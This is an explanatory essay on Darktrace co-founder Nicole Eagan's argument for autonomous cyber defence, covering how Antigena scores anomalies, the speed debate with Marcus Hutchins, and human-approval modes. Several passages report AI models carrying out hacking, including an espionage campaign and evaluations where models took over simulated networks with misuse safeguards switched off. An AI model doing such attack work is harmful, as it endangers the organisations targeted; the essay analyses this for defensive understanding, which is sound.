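# Nicole Eagan's case for autonomous response in cyber defence

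## Nicole Eagan, Darktrace and how Antigena works

Nicole Eagan is a technology executive and a co-founder of Darktrace, a British cyber-security company. As its chief executive in the second half of the 2010s, she argued for autonomous response, in which software chooses and carries out a defensive action against a suspected attack without waiting for a person to approve it. She believed that attacks had become too fast for human security teams, and that companies should therefore let software stop an attack from spreading while people worked out what had happened and repaired the damage. Darktrace turned the idea into a product called Antigena, named after the antibodies of the immune system. Most of the detailed public information about how Antigena works comes from documents that Darktrace wrote to sell the product or, in one case, shares in the company.

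### Eagan and the company

Eagan came to security from marketing. Zonebourse's *Nicole Eagan*, an entry on a French investor-data site, lists global marketing posts at Peregrine Systems from 2001 and Quest Software from 2004. It then lists her as chief marketing officer at VerityStream and Autonomy, the British software company that Mike Lynch ran until Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2011. Constellation Research's *Nicole Eagan*, an analyst firm's profile, adds Oracle and HP, and work for startups and in venture capital.

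Lynch's investment firm, Invoke Capital, backed Darktrace, and several of Darktrace's managers had worked at Autonomy. According to *Leading Autonomous Cyber AI*, the registration document for Darktrace's 2021 stock-market listing, a group of mathematicians and people with backgrounds in government intelligence founded the company in Cambridge in 2013. In an interview with Information Age, a British technology magazine, Eagan named the intelligence agencies as GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and MI5, its domestic security service.

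Eagan led the company from 2014, according to Worth's *Nicole Eagan*, a magazine profile. She became chief strategy and AI officer in 2020, according to Zonebourse. In that post she oversaw corporate, product and partnership strategy and helped govern how Darktrace used AI in its products. Poppy Gustafsson was chief executive by the time of the listing. Eagan now seems to be a co-founder and outside adviser. Darktrace's leadership page lists her as an external member of its community, though it still describes her in the strategy and AI post.

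Darktrace left the London Stock Exchange in October 2024, when Thoma Bravo, the American private equity firm that still owns it, completed its purchase for about $5.3 billion. Technology Magazine's *How Darktrace is Approaching Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* reports that the company has nearly 10,000 customers and more than 2,400 employees. Darktrace has since changed leaders twice, and it named Ed Jennings chief executive in March 2026 (Darktrace, 2026).

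### The immune-system idea

Eagan started from the premise that an attacker with enough time and methods can enter any network. Anyone from the intelligence world knew this, she told Information Age, but security companies had traditionally built walls around networks. It therefore made sense to look for intruders inside the network, where they have to move around and will probably do so in unusual ways.

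In a May 2017 interview with Helena Vieira, managing editor of LSE Business Review, Eagan compared conventional defences to skin, which keeps out most viruses and bacteria but not all of them. The immune system deals with the rest because it has a sense of self, meaning it can tell what belongs to the body from what does not. She said Darktrace's software builds a similar sense of self for a company. It analyses 400 data features for every user and device, and for the data they access, to learn how each user or device normally behaves. Darktrace calls this learned model a pattern of life. The software treats activity that fits the pattern as probably harmless and analyses anything else further.

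The immune system analogy is a little selective. A real immune system also keeps a record of past infections, which is why vaccines work, and an antibody binds to one particular target. Both features are closer to the older security methods Eagan was arguing against than to the one she was selling.

The learning is mostly unsupervised. In supervised learning, people give an algorithm examples they have already labelled, such as files marked "malware" or "harmless", and the algorithm learns to label new ones. An unsupervised algorithm finds regularities in unlabelled data, in this case the ordinary traffic of one company. An observation that fits none of those regularities stands out, even if nobody has described that kind of attack to the algorithm beforehand.

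Darktrace gave investors a fuller account in 2021. Several algorithms with different strengths run at once on every user and device, competing to supply the best model of normal behaviour. A further layer weights them using recursive Bayesian estimation, which updates a probability as each new piece of evidence arrives, starting from the previous result. Suppose one algorithm has repeatedly flagged a server's nightly backups, which have always been harmless. Its next high score for that server should count for less, while its scores for other machines keep their weight. The software also groups devices by behaviour, so that it can compare a laptop with similar laptops as well as with its own past.

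### What Eagan wanted to replace

Many security products work from signatures, identifying marks of malware that someone has already caught and studied. Others use machine learning trained on all known malware to find anything similar. Eagan told Information Age that this was the more common kind of machine learning in security, and she rejected it for two reasons.

One of Eagan's points was about coverage. Many threats are new, and many involve no malware. An employee who steals files may use only the company's own tools. A 2018 Darktrace white paper on Antigena describes a case at a hotel chain in Asia that fits her point well. Someone logged in from outside with the valid password of a person who had recently left the company, moved from computer to computer by remote desktop, reached the property management system and downloaded a large volume of data. According to Darktrace, the intruder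 stood out because the connections and data volumes were far outside the normal pattern for those machines.

Her other reason was that a system trained in a laboratory won't reflect what is normal on a particular company's network. Even two global banks, she said, run completely different networks. This is a better argument for learning what is normal on site than for ignoring past attacks, and a defender could sensibly learn from both the site and past attacks.

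According to the registration document, a signature can also arrive too late to prevent damage from a fast attack, because a security company must first discover the new attack, analyse it and send the signature to its customers.

A playbook, by contrast, is a set of response steps that a security team writes in advance for a machine to carry out when a given alert appears. The objections to playbooks come from the white paper, not from Eagan's interviews. Teams must understand how their security procedures fit with the rest of the business before they can write the rules, and must then keep the rules up to date. Darktrace argued that patching the weakness is often quicker. It also complained that pre-programmed tools tend to have one blunt response, a block or a quarantine, so a minor match can throw a user off the network.

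Darktrace's product centred on learning what is normal, but it relied on older methods more than the company's slogans suggested. Eagan told Vieira that there were no training data sets, but by 2021 Darktrace was telling investors that it supplemented unsupervised learning with deep learning and some supervised learning. In the same document, it said conventional perimeter products would remain important for many years, with Darktrace working alongside them. Antigena could also enforce what amount to fixed rules. For instance, a customer could set it to block the anonymising network Tor or an old file-transfer protocol.

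### From anomaly to action

Unusual behaviour is not necessarily hostile. People change jobs, start projects and buy new equipment, so a system that blocked everything unusual would be unbearable to work with. Antigena therefore has to identify which unusual behaviour needs stopping, and the Darktrace white paper describes how it does this in roughly four steps.

1. The detection software compares current activity with the normal behaviour of the device, its peer group and the wider organisation, and picks out anomalies. Several weak signs can count together.
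2. It calculates a threat level for the device. Earlier anomalies stay in the calculation, so the score can climb as an incident goes on.
3. Antigena does nothing until the score passes a threshold. Customers can also restrict it to certain kinds of risk, such as external attacks or insider threats.
4. Above the threshold, Antigena selects an action in proportion to the threat and aims it at the unusual activity alone. Depending on the customer's settings, it either carries out the action at once or holds it for a person's approval.

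The white paper gives no formula for the score and no value for the threshold, so a reader can follow the logic but cannot tell how unusual a laptop's behaviour must become before Antigena acts.

The range of possible actions is wide:

- On a network, Antigena can interrupt a single connection with a TCP reset, a message that makes the two computers drop the link between them. It can also reconfigure the network or its perimeter, or exclude a device altogether.
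- With user accounts, it can change permissions, end active sessions, reset a password or freeze the account.
- In cloud services, it can stop the sharing of a document, edit the permissions on stored data or shut down a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on someone else's hardware.
- In email, it can hold back messages that resemble one that has already infected a user, or remove them from inboxes.

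A mistaken TCP reset may delay an employee by a few seconds, but a mistaken shutdown of a virtual machine could take a service offline, so it matters a great deal that Antigena's responses are proportionate. In factories and power stations, where an error could be dangerous, Darktrace typically placed Antigena at the border between the industrial equipment and the office network.

Darktrace gives the hypothetical example of a device that has begun beaconing to a server in Portugal. Beaconing means contacting an outside server at intervals, as infected machines do to collect an attacker's instructions. The device's score passes the minimum threshold, and Antigena blocks that one connection. Everything else on the machine works as before.

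The malicious program then switches to a fallback channel. The first incident still counts towards the threat level, so the level rises and Antigena enforces the pattern of life of the device's peer group. The device can make only the connections and data transfers that it or similar devices typically make. If the threat escalates again, Antigena restricts the device to its own pattern of life. This blocks connections that the second stage allowed, such as one to a file server that a colleague's laptop uses every day but this laptop has never used. The limits stay in place long enough for the security team to investigate and clean the machine.

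According to Darktrace, the user could carry on with normal applications and file shares throughout and never notice. That follows from the design if the person's work that day resembles their past work, but it is less certain if they have just started something new. An intruder who managed to stay within the device's normal behaviour would also get through at every stage, because Antigena permits whatever is normal.

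Two real cases show the same logic. In ChannelBuzz.ca's *Darktrace launches Antigena with autonomous defense against attacks* (2017), David Masson, Darktrace's manager in Canada, described an insider at a test customer who was after the organisation's strategy papers on Brexit. The man had opened files he did not normally open and was uploading a large amount of data. Antigena blocked the transfer and left the rest of the machine alone.

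The other case, from the white paper, concerns an employee of a financial firm who opened a malicious attachment in her personal webmail. Her laptop contacted a rarely seen outside domain and began to download a suspicious program, which the software scored as highly anomalous. Antigena acted only later, when the program began to encrypt files on shared drives, and blocked it from writing encrypted files there. The security team was not on site. In this case, a strong anomaly alone did not trigger a response. The threshold allowed for some odd behaviour, but it also let the attack reach its first attempts at damage.

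### Dates and names

Sources disagree about when Antigena appeared, mainly because it launched twice. Darktrace (2016) announced the product on 1 March 2016, with separate modules for internet access, messaging and network connections. ChannelBuzz.ca reports a limited release to about 20 customers that year. Darktrace (2017) announced general sale on 5 April 2017. The company has since used both dates. Its registration document gives 2016, while *Darktrace Antigena autonomously blocks seven threats per minute*, a 2018 notice carried by Cambridge Network, dates the launch to one year earlier. A date of 2015 is too early for either launch.

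Darktrace (2018) released version 2 on 11 September, with autonomous response for cloud services and a new email module. Once Antigena had detected an attack on one device, the module was meant to stop the same campaign from reaching the victim's colleagues. A separate product, Antigena Email, followed in 2019.

The Antigena name then gradually faded. By the end of 2024 the company was selling an ActiveAI Security Platform, and Digitalisation World's *Darktrace launches Darktrace ActiveAI Security Platform* lists autonomous response among its capabilities, alongside attack simulation and recovery. Technology Magazine still called the technology Antigena in a 2025 profile, which quotes Eagan from April of that year. She was making nearly the same claim as before, that Darktrace could spot a new and targeted attack, from an insider or an outsider, and contain it in seconds.

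Darktrace (2026) presented the current version, the Behavioral Defense Platform, on 3 August. It still combines continuous monitoring of behaviour with autonomous response, and Darktrace now offers that protection for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) as well as for people and infrastructure.

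## Do attacks move too fast for people to stop?

Eagan's reason for letting Antigena act without approval was speed. Ten days after her LSE Business Review interview in May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread around the world. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. WannaCry copied itself from machine to machine through a flaw in Windows file sharing, without anyone directing it, and disrupted hospitals and doctors' surgeries in England. In extra comments to the magazine, which Vieira published below the interview, Darktrace wrote that ransomware was "too fast and automated for human security teams to keep up".

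Over the next two years Eagan built this into a general argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Automated attacks spread through an organisation in seconds.
2. A human team needs minutes or hours to notice an attack, agree on a response and carry it out.
3. Attackers will add AI, which will make their attacks faster and harder to recognise.
4. Therefore only software that acts by itself can contain them in time.

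The fullest version of this argument is Dixon and Eagan's June 2019 World Economic Forum article, *3 ways AI will change the nature of cyber attacks*. They attribute WannaCry's success to its ability to move through an organisation "in a matter of seconds", and conclude that "only AI can play AI at its own game".

If worms spread faster than people can respond, a company has a reason to let software act without human approval. That alone doesn't justify buying software that learns, because a fixed rule can act just as quickly. To justify learning software, Eagan also needed to show that attackers use AI and that their AI gets past fixed rules. She often treated these as one claim, but the evidence for each is very different.

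Darktrace's comments on WannaCry were more modest than the later argument. Darktrace recommended backups, recovery plans and drills, and admitted that no single measure would be enough. It also pointed out that companies are slow to install patches because they have to test them first. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before WannaCry appeared.

### The two-second claim

Jacob (2018), in *Darktrace has announced that it has raised $50 million in Series E*, reported Darktrace's claim that Antigena responds "within 2 seconds to the earliest signs of threat". Eagan made a slightly softer claim in February 2019 on MIT Technology Review's *AI is real now* (2019), a podcast that Darktrace sponsored. She said the software could respond in less than two seconds on average, which was critical when attacks "move at machine speed", meaning at the speed of software rather than people.

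Neither source explains how Darktrace measured the two seconds or when it started counting. The starting point matters because Antigena waits for the threat score to pass its threshold. At the financial firm described earlier, it acted when the encryption began, not at the suspicious download. Two seconds is believable as the delay between crossing the threshold and cutting a connection, but a two-second delay after "the earliest signs of threat" doesn't fit Darktrace's own example.

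### Attackers with AI

Eagan told Vieira that security was becoming a battle of algorithms against algorithms, and that Darktrace had already seen one AI attack, inside a network in India. She said the attack observed the network to find a way to blend into its background activity, but Darktrace's algorithms were superior and quickly removed it.

She was more cautious four months later. "We haven't seen much artificial intelligence or machine learning used by the attackers," she said at a conference that September, according to SiliconANGLE's *The hackers are winning*. She mentioned recent activity in India, where attackers had planted malware that only observed network activity and stored the data using automated tools. This is probably the same incident, but it now sounds much more ordinary, since plenty of spying software watches and records without learning anything. Neither interview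 includes a malware sample, a technical analysis or any other way to tell whether the program adapted to what it saw, so the India case is weak evidence that attackers were using AI in 2017.

Her later statements varied on how far attackers had begun to use AI. When Darktrace (2018) announced new funding in September 2018, Eagan spoke of a time when "we begin to see real-world attacks leveraging offensive AI", her term for attacks that use machine learning to adapt, imitate people or choose their next step. In the podcast five months later, she said it was still early days and Darktrace had seen only indications of such attacks. In March 2019, *Darktrace CEO* (Hackett, 2019) quoted her prediction of "a full-on war of algorithms" and reported that she had seen early glimpses of it. The same article cites a survey, commissioned by another security vendor, in which 91% of 400 security professionals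 worried about attackers using AI. The survey did not measure whether such attacks were happening.

The tone was firm again in June 2019, when Dixon and Eagan wrote that AI-powered attacks were "not a hypothetical future concept". But they went on to list the ingredients for such attacks: sophisticated malware, ruthless criminals and open-source AI research. Their main example was Emotet, a program that used conventional automation to steal its victims' email and insert itself into their existing conversations. They called it a prototype AI attack and described how AI might help it write more convincing messages.

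Two of the three changes Dixon and Eagan expected AI to bring were also about disguise. AI would imitate trusted people and hide in a network's routine traffic. Only the third was about speed. They noted that skilled intruders already stay hidden for months by moving slowly, which is long enough for someone to approve a response if anyone notices the intruder. Better disguise is therefore a good reason to improve detection, which Darktrace also sold, but a poor reason to take people out of the decision.

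Eagan's forecast that attackers would use AI has held up fairly well, though. In 2017 she asked whether more AI attacks would come that year, in 2020 or in 2025, and said nobody knew. The last date was about right. CrowdStrike (2026), the announcement of an American security company's annual threat report, describes malware that Fancy Bear, a Russian state-linked group, used to automate reconnaissance and document collection with a large language model. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its Claude model had done most of the hacking work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But Eagan had spoken as if such attacks were already under way about eight years before the well-documented cases.

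### The race in numbers

Breakout time, the usual measure of an attacker's speed, is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another machine or to higher privileges. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began stealing data within four minutes of getting in.

CrowdStrike draws on its own threat hunters and analysts, who track more than 280 named groups. In its announcement, the company doesn't say how many intrusions it averaged or how it determined when each one began. It also sells protection against fast attacks. A few slow intrusions could have pulled the average up, in which case most attackers would take less than 29 minutes.

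Suppose, generously, that an alert goes off the moment the attacker gets in. Here is how three kinds of response would do against CrowdStrike's figures:

| Response, timed from the alert | Breakout at 27 seconds | Data theft at 4 minutes | Breakout at 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts after 2 seconds | 25 seconds to spare | 3 min 58 s to spare | 28 min 58 s to spare |
| A person approves after 15 minutes | 14 min 33 s late | 11 minutes late | 14 minutes to spare |
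| The team finishes repairs after 30 minutes | 29 min 33 s late | 26 minutes late | 1 minute late |

Eagan is plainly right about the fastest intruders, since no one can find a person, explain the problem and get approval in 27 seconds. A person who answers within 15 minutes is quick enough against the average intruder, but the margin is shrinking. CrowdStrike describes the average of 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. Another increase of the same size would bring the average below 18 minutes.

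The generous assumption about the alert matters more than anything in the table. Containment (stopping the attack from spreading) works only if detection and response together take less time than the breakout time. If detection takes ten minutes, the two-second response is too late for both of the fast attacks. It still comes 19 minutes before the average attack breaks out, while the response that needs human approval comes only four minutes before. So a fast reaction helps most when detection is fast too, and Darktrace's two-second figure seems to cover only the reaction.

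### Hutchins's objection

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry in 2017 by activating a kill switch in its code. In September 2026 he attacked the idea of an AI speed race in *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay on his website, MalwareTech. His main target was the "AI SOC", a security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles incidents) in which generative AI does most of the analysts' work. Much of his criticism also applies to Eagan's argument.

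The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. At that rate, a one-minute delay multiplies the infections by more than 130. Slammer is a very strong argument for automatic containment, and it used no AI. Emotet, the prototype in Dixon and Eagan's article, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time police took it down in 2021. It used ordinary code to insert itself into people's email threads.

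Hutchins says that when vendors talk about machine speed, they mean the small part of an attack that people still carry out by hand, which is moving from a first foothold to privileged accounts. He believes attackers could automate most of this with a simple script but haven't bothered because they are already winning.

Hutchins doesn't accept falling breakout times as evidence that AI is making attacks faster. CrowdStrike's graph shows those times dropping steadily from 2021, and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. He allowed that AI could still be keeping the trend going but found little evidence of it. CrowdStrike also reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89%, but that figure measures how much those groups did and doesn't show that AI made any of their breakouts faster.

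Hutchins also thought the vendors were speeding up the wrong step. After a SOC raises an alert, somebody has to check it, declare an incident, review it and get other departments to agree on a remedy, which can take days. If repairs take 30 minutes and the average breakout takes 29, the average human attacker breaks out before the repair is finished, even if an AI sorts alerts in milliseconds.

This is a strong argument against products that only sort alerts. It is weaker against Antigena, which can cut a connection before any repair starts. His complaint that language models are slow also mostly doesn't apply to Antigena as Eagan described it, because its scoring relied on statistical models of behaviour. But he identified a problem for any quick containment, which is that an intruder who has stolen a working password can carry on from another machine while the team cleans the first. Blocking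 one suspicious connection won't help much then, so Antigena would have to freeze the account or reset the password, which it can do if the customer allows it.

Hutchins's own remedy, like Eagan's, doesn't wait for an analyst. Some alerts, such as those for programs that harvest stored passwords, almost never go off by accident. He wants these alerts to lock the account at once and cut the machine off from the company network and the internet. Most products that protect individual computers can already do this. He calls this "shoot first, ask questions later" and reasons that a company can always reconnect a laptop but "can't un-ransom a network". His approach is much blunter than Antigena's, which would typically start by blocking a single connection.

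So Hutchins disputes only the need for AI, not for speed. He seems to be right about clear-cut alerts, since a fixed rule is as fast as a learned model and much easier to understand. Eagan's case is stronger when the attacker does nothing obviously malicious, like the intruder at the Asian hotel chain who logged in with a valid password. No simple rule about forbidden programs would have caught that. But an automatic response is also most likely to affect an innocent employee when behaviour is ambiguous.

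Hutchins would rather avoid having to outpace attackers. He recommends a Windows feature called Credential Guard, which keeps stored passwords where an intruder on the machine can't reach them. He also wants a different administrator password on every computer, and internal barriers that stop most machines from connecting to each other. An attacker's speed matters much less if there is nothing useful to steal on the first machine.

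### What AI attackers can do now

Part of the essay is now badly out of date. Hutchins argued that AI attackers were overrated, citing a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. He estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers.

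AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had already reported a better result in May 2026. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder test, on a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models took over the network in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts this at 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lowest estimate, even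 though it attacked a much better defended network.

This refutes Hutchins's claim that AI attackers are feeble and expensive, and weakens his claim that hardening is enough. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI team responded to incidents. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Credential Guard was also off, because it didn't work well with the simulation, so the test left out the defence that Hutchins had used as his main example.

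The test is weak evidence for Eagan's speed argument. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. These times cover the whole attack, so they aren't comparable with breakout times, but 15 hours is long enough for about sixty 15-minute approvals in a row. The models showed skill and persistence more than speed. A human team that noticed the attack early would have had time to act, though a company with nobody on duty overnight might not notice until it was over.

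Criminals can use open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, but they can't simply use OpenAI's best model with its safeguards off. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months in attack ability, and the gap was narrower in a later comparison.

Attackers appear to have started using such tools in earnest. In September Hutchins wrote that AI-automated attacks were extremely rare. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using AI agents built on software originally meant for security testing, which worked faster than people and cost little to run. But the agency found no new weaknesses among those they exploited. The agents were noisy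 and easy to detect, and standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Hutchins's account of how many attackers use AI is now out of date, but the NCSC gave much the same advice as he did.

Eagan also claims that only AI can stop AI. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warns in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

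Early experiments give Eagan's case more support, though it is limited. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated networks. In a military scenario, a defender running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario the attacker got through, but it took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines. These results show that AI can help to contain AI, but not that Hutchins's automatic quarantine would have done worse. Every successful move from one machine to another relied on credentials, which is where he would have put the defences.

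In the company scenario, a smaller defending model took about 20 minutes to detect the attacker, and Opus 4.6 took roughly ten times as long. With detection that slow, even a two-second response would come too late for the fastest intrusions in CrowdStrike's figures.

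## How much human oversight Eagan thought was needed

Eagan wanted software to act first, but she still gave people a large role in defending a network. Between 2016 and 2019, she changed that role from deciding what to do about a threat to supervising software that had already acted.

Her Information Age interview is undated, but she probably gave it in the second half of 2016, since she mentions a funding round "back in July" and the "three short years" since Darktrace's founding in 2013. At that point, she said, the software found threats and displayed them, while people supplied the business context, judged how worrying each threat was and decided what to do. Automatic action would be the next phase. Customers wanted the AI to make suggestions, but she thought its most important use would be to slow an attack down while people caught up. So even in this cautious account, the software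 would act before anyone had made a decision.

Darktrace seems to have added an approval mode to Antigena more to win over nervous customers than because Eagan thought the technology needed a safeguard. In Digitalisation World's *Immune system fights back*, an announcement that appears to date from Antigena's first launch in early 2016, Darktrace promised to neutralise live threats "without requiring human intervention". WIRED's *Darktrace's AI is now automatically responding to hacks*, an article from the general launch in 2017, reported that some companies were unwilling to let a machine make their decisions. Darktrace introduced the mode, in which Antigena had to get approval, because of what it learned from early testers.

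She more or less confirmed this in February 2019, on the MIT Technology Review podcast that Darktrace sponsored. By then the AI would "detect, investigate, and take the action", but she said security staff needed time to trust it, especially if they had never worked with AI. Darktrace therefore let the AI recommend an action and had a person confirm it. Once people saw it "making the right recommendation every time", they would let it act alone.

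Four months later, Dixon and Eagan left approval out. They wrote that AI would fight a developing attack in the short term, while human teams would "oversee the AI's decision-making" and do the repair work that makes an organisation more resilient.

Eagan's view changed most on who should judge a threat. In 2016 that was a person's job, but by 2019 the software investigated the threat and chose the response. Her reason for automation, to give people more time, hardly changed, and she still left the longer-term repair to them.

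### Human confirmation and active mode

In its 2018 white paper, Darktrace describes two settings for Antigena. In human confirmation mode, Antigena proposes an action and waits for the security team to approve it. The team can approve it in the Threat Visualizer, Darktrace's graphical display of network activity, or with one tap in a phone app. In active mode, Antigena acts immediately within limits the customer has set, and the team can watch what it does through the same two tools.

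A customer can choose either mode for the whole organisation or for a single device, system or group of users. For example, it could run office laptops in active mode but require human approval for actions on the payroll server. It can also limit Antigena to certain kinds of threat and choose where to introduce it first. Most customers who introduced Antigena in stages began with the office network and email, then added cloud services.

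Darktrace doesn't mention a setting based on how drastic an action is. A customer might well want Antigena to cut a connection by itself but ask before freezing an account. With the settings in the white paper, the customer could only approximate this by choosing which devices and users to leave in confirmation mode.

### When nobody approves

Confirmation mode works only if someone responds to Antigena's proposals. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer that was using this mode. The attack began when one device downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted. Antigena proposed blocking the connection, but nobody approved the block. When the device contacted the same server again, Antigena proposed blocking all the device's outgoing traffic, and nobody approved that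 either.

The device then made more than 160,000 failed connections to other machines inside the company, which is how an intruder maps a network. After four days with no unusual activity, it tried to reach 38 other devices with a remote administration tool and planted a malicious file on 28 of them. Antigena proposed one action at 08:03 and a more severe one at 08:43. By the end, at least 40 devices were encrypting files.

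Darktrace's *Phantom Footprints* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a device at an education-sector customer downloaded GhostSocks in December 2025. GhostSocks lets attackers route their traffic through a victim's computer so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Antigena's successor proposed a block, which the customer would have had to apply by hand. Two days later the device downloaded several more malicious programs. The software proposed restricting the device to its peer group's normal behaviour and then cutting off all its outbound traffic, but the downloads continued.

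These cases show how dangerous it is to leave approvals unattended. They are weaker evidence that people are too slow, because the first customer had days to respond. Someone checking the app once a day would probably have isolated the device before the attack spread.

Heinemeyer, who worked for Darktrace, also says that active mode would have ended the attack at the first download. That is plausible, since Antigena proposed a block there, but Antigena let a suspicious download go ahead at the financial firm described earlier. Darktrace also chose which cases to publish. A case in which a person rightly rejected a bad proposal would be just as relevant, but it would do little to promote Darktrace's product.

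AAA Washington, an American motoring club that also sells insurance and travel, shows how the transition is meant to go. *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response* (Nichols, 2022), a guest post on Darktrace's blog, gives an account from one of the club's security analysts. The club had nobody to respond around the clock and worried about an attack at three in the morning. It was "naturally risk-averse", so it started in confirmation mode. Antigena took about two weeks to learn the network. The team soon found that Antigena's actions were extremely accurate, and it never quarantined a device.

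Nichols says the club used confirmation mode "initially" and that he now gets notifications of autonomous actions on his phone, so the club evidently switched to autonomous mode, though he doesn't say when. Antigena took two weeks to learn, but the club may have kept approving actions for much longer. The switch mattered for the club because, in confirmation mode, Antigena couldn't act at three in the morning unless someone woke up to approve the action.

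Dave Palmer, then Darktrace's director of technology, saw another danger in requiring human approval. He told WIRED in 2017 that attackers could learn which parts of a company still relied on people and target them because the response there would be slower. He gave no example of an attacker doing this, but a cautious customer could easily create the weakness he described. Companies are most likely to leave their most important servers in confirmation mode, because a mistaken block does the most damage there, and attackers most want to reach those same servers.

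### Other ways to keep people in charge

Approving each action is the strictest form of oversight. A company can instead supervise the software, letting it act but giving someone the power to reverse the result. Or it can set limits beforehand and leave the software alone within them. Active mode combines supervision with limits.

If Antigena needs approval to act, an attack that happens when nobody is on duty continues until someone arrives. If it acts under supervision, it stops the attack, but an employee it blocks by mistake stays blocked until someone arrives. Limits apply at any hour, but they cover only the situations that somebody anticipated.

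By 2019 Eagan firmly supported supervision within limits. Dixon and Eagan don't explain whether the overseers could stop an action or only review it. If Antigena really responds within about two seconds, the overseers could only reverse an action afterwards. Reversal works well for a dropped connection but less well for a virtual machine that Antigena shut down halfway through a job.

Darktrace's recent products make the option to reverse a response more explicit. Darktrace's *Introducing Darktrace MCP* (2026) lists a command to clear, confirm, extend or reactivate a response in Secure AI, the company's product for monitoring how employees use AI tools. The announcement covers connecting AI assistants to Darktrace's software, so an assistant could also issue the command. Darktrace advises customers to keep human oversight of any action that could cause disruption.

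### What a run of correct recommendations proves

Eagan bases her case for leaving confirmation mode on the software's record. She says people let it act alone because they see it get things right every time. Managers come to trust new employees in roughly the same way, but a perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a customer reviews 100 proposals and all of them are right. If each proposal independently has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. With an error rate of 3%, that is just under 5%, so the customer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. But with an error rate of 1%, the chance is 37%, so the customer has no good way to tell a system that is wrong once in 100 times from one that is never wrong.

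| Correct proposals in a row | Error rate the customer can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 14% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

Nichols doesn't say how many proposals AAA Washington reviewed. If it was a few dozen, Antigena could have been wrong about several percent of its proposals without the team seeing a mistake.

Rare situations are a bigger problem. For example, a server might send out huge amounts of data because the company is merging with another. If one proposal in 100 concerns an unusual case like this, and Antigena gets all of them wrong and everything else right, its overall error rate is 1%. There is still a 37% chance that no unusual case comes up in 100 proposals and Antigena makes no mistakes. If one does come up and Antigena handles it correctly, the customer learns almost nothing about how it will handle the next one.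 Business context also matters most in these cases, and in 2016 Eagan said that people had to supply it.

In AAA Washington's first week using Darktrace's software, it detected a backup machine sending a gigabyte to an East Coast data centre every other night. The team hadn't known about the transfers. Nichols doesn't say whether they were harmful, and they could easily have been routine backups, so someone who knows the company has to check.

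A record of proposals also leaves out the attacks that Antigena missed, because it never proposed anything for them. The software is still changing during a trial, too. Palmer said it reached about 80% of its intelligence after a month and peaked after a year. He didn't explain how Darktrace measured this, but if he was right, a customer who tests Antigena in its first few weeks is testing a weaker version than the one it will later rely on, which is mildly reassuring unless the network also changes.

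A customer does not have to approve every action forever. A mistaken connection reset does little harm, while ignoring a good proposal can let ransomware spread, as it did in Heinemeyer's case. An error rate of 3% is therefore acceptable for the mildest actions, and 100 good proposals are enough to justify handing those over. They are far too few to justify handing over the decision to shut down a server that thousands of people use. Eagan's argument supports handing over small, reversible actions, but she applied it to active mode as a whole.

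### Approval by habit

A long run of good advice can also lead the person reviewing it to follow the machine without checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a simulated flying task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described in 1999, people with an imperfect automated aid missed events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its wrong advice when other, reliable instruments contradicted it.

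The task wasn't cyber-security, and a security analyst may be more suspicious than a laboratory volunteer. But in confirmation mode, as in the study, the system is usually right and the user only has to tap a button. An analyst who has approved 99 good proposals will probably look less closely at the next one.

This undermines Eagan's test as well as the safeguard. If people approve out of habit, 100 approvals in a row don't show that the 100 recommendations were correct. A customer could check by adding a few deliberately bad proposals to the queue and counting how many are approved. Otherwise, it should have someone other than the approver review a sample of approved actions.

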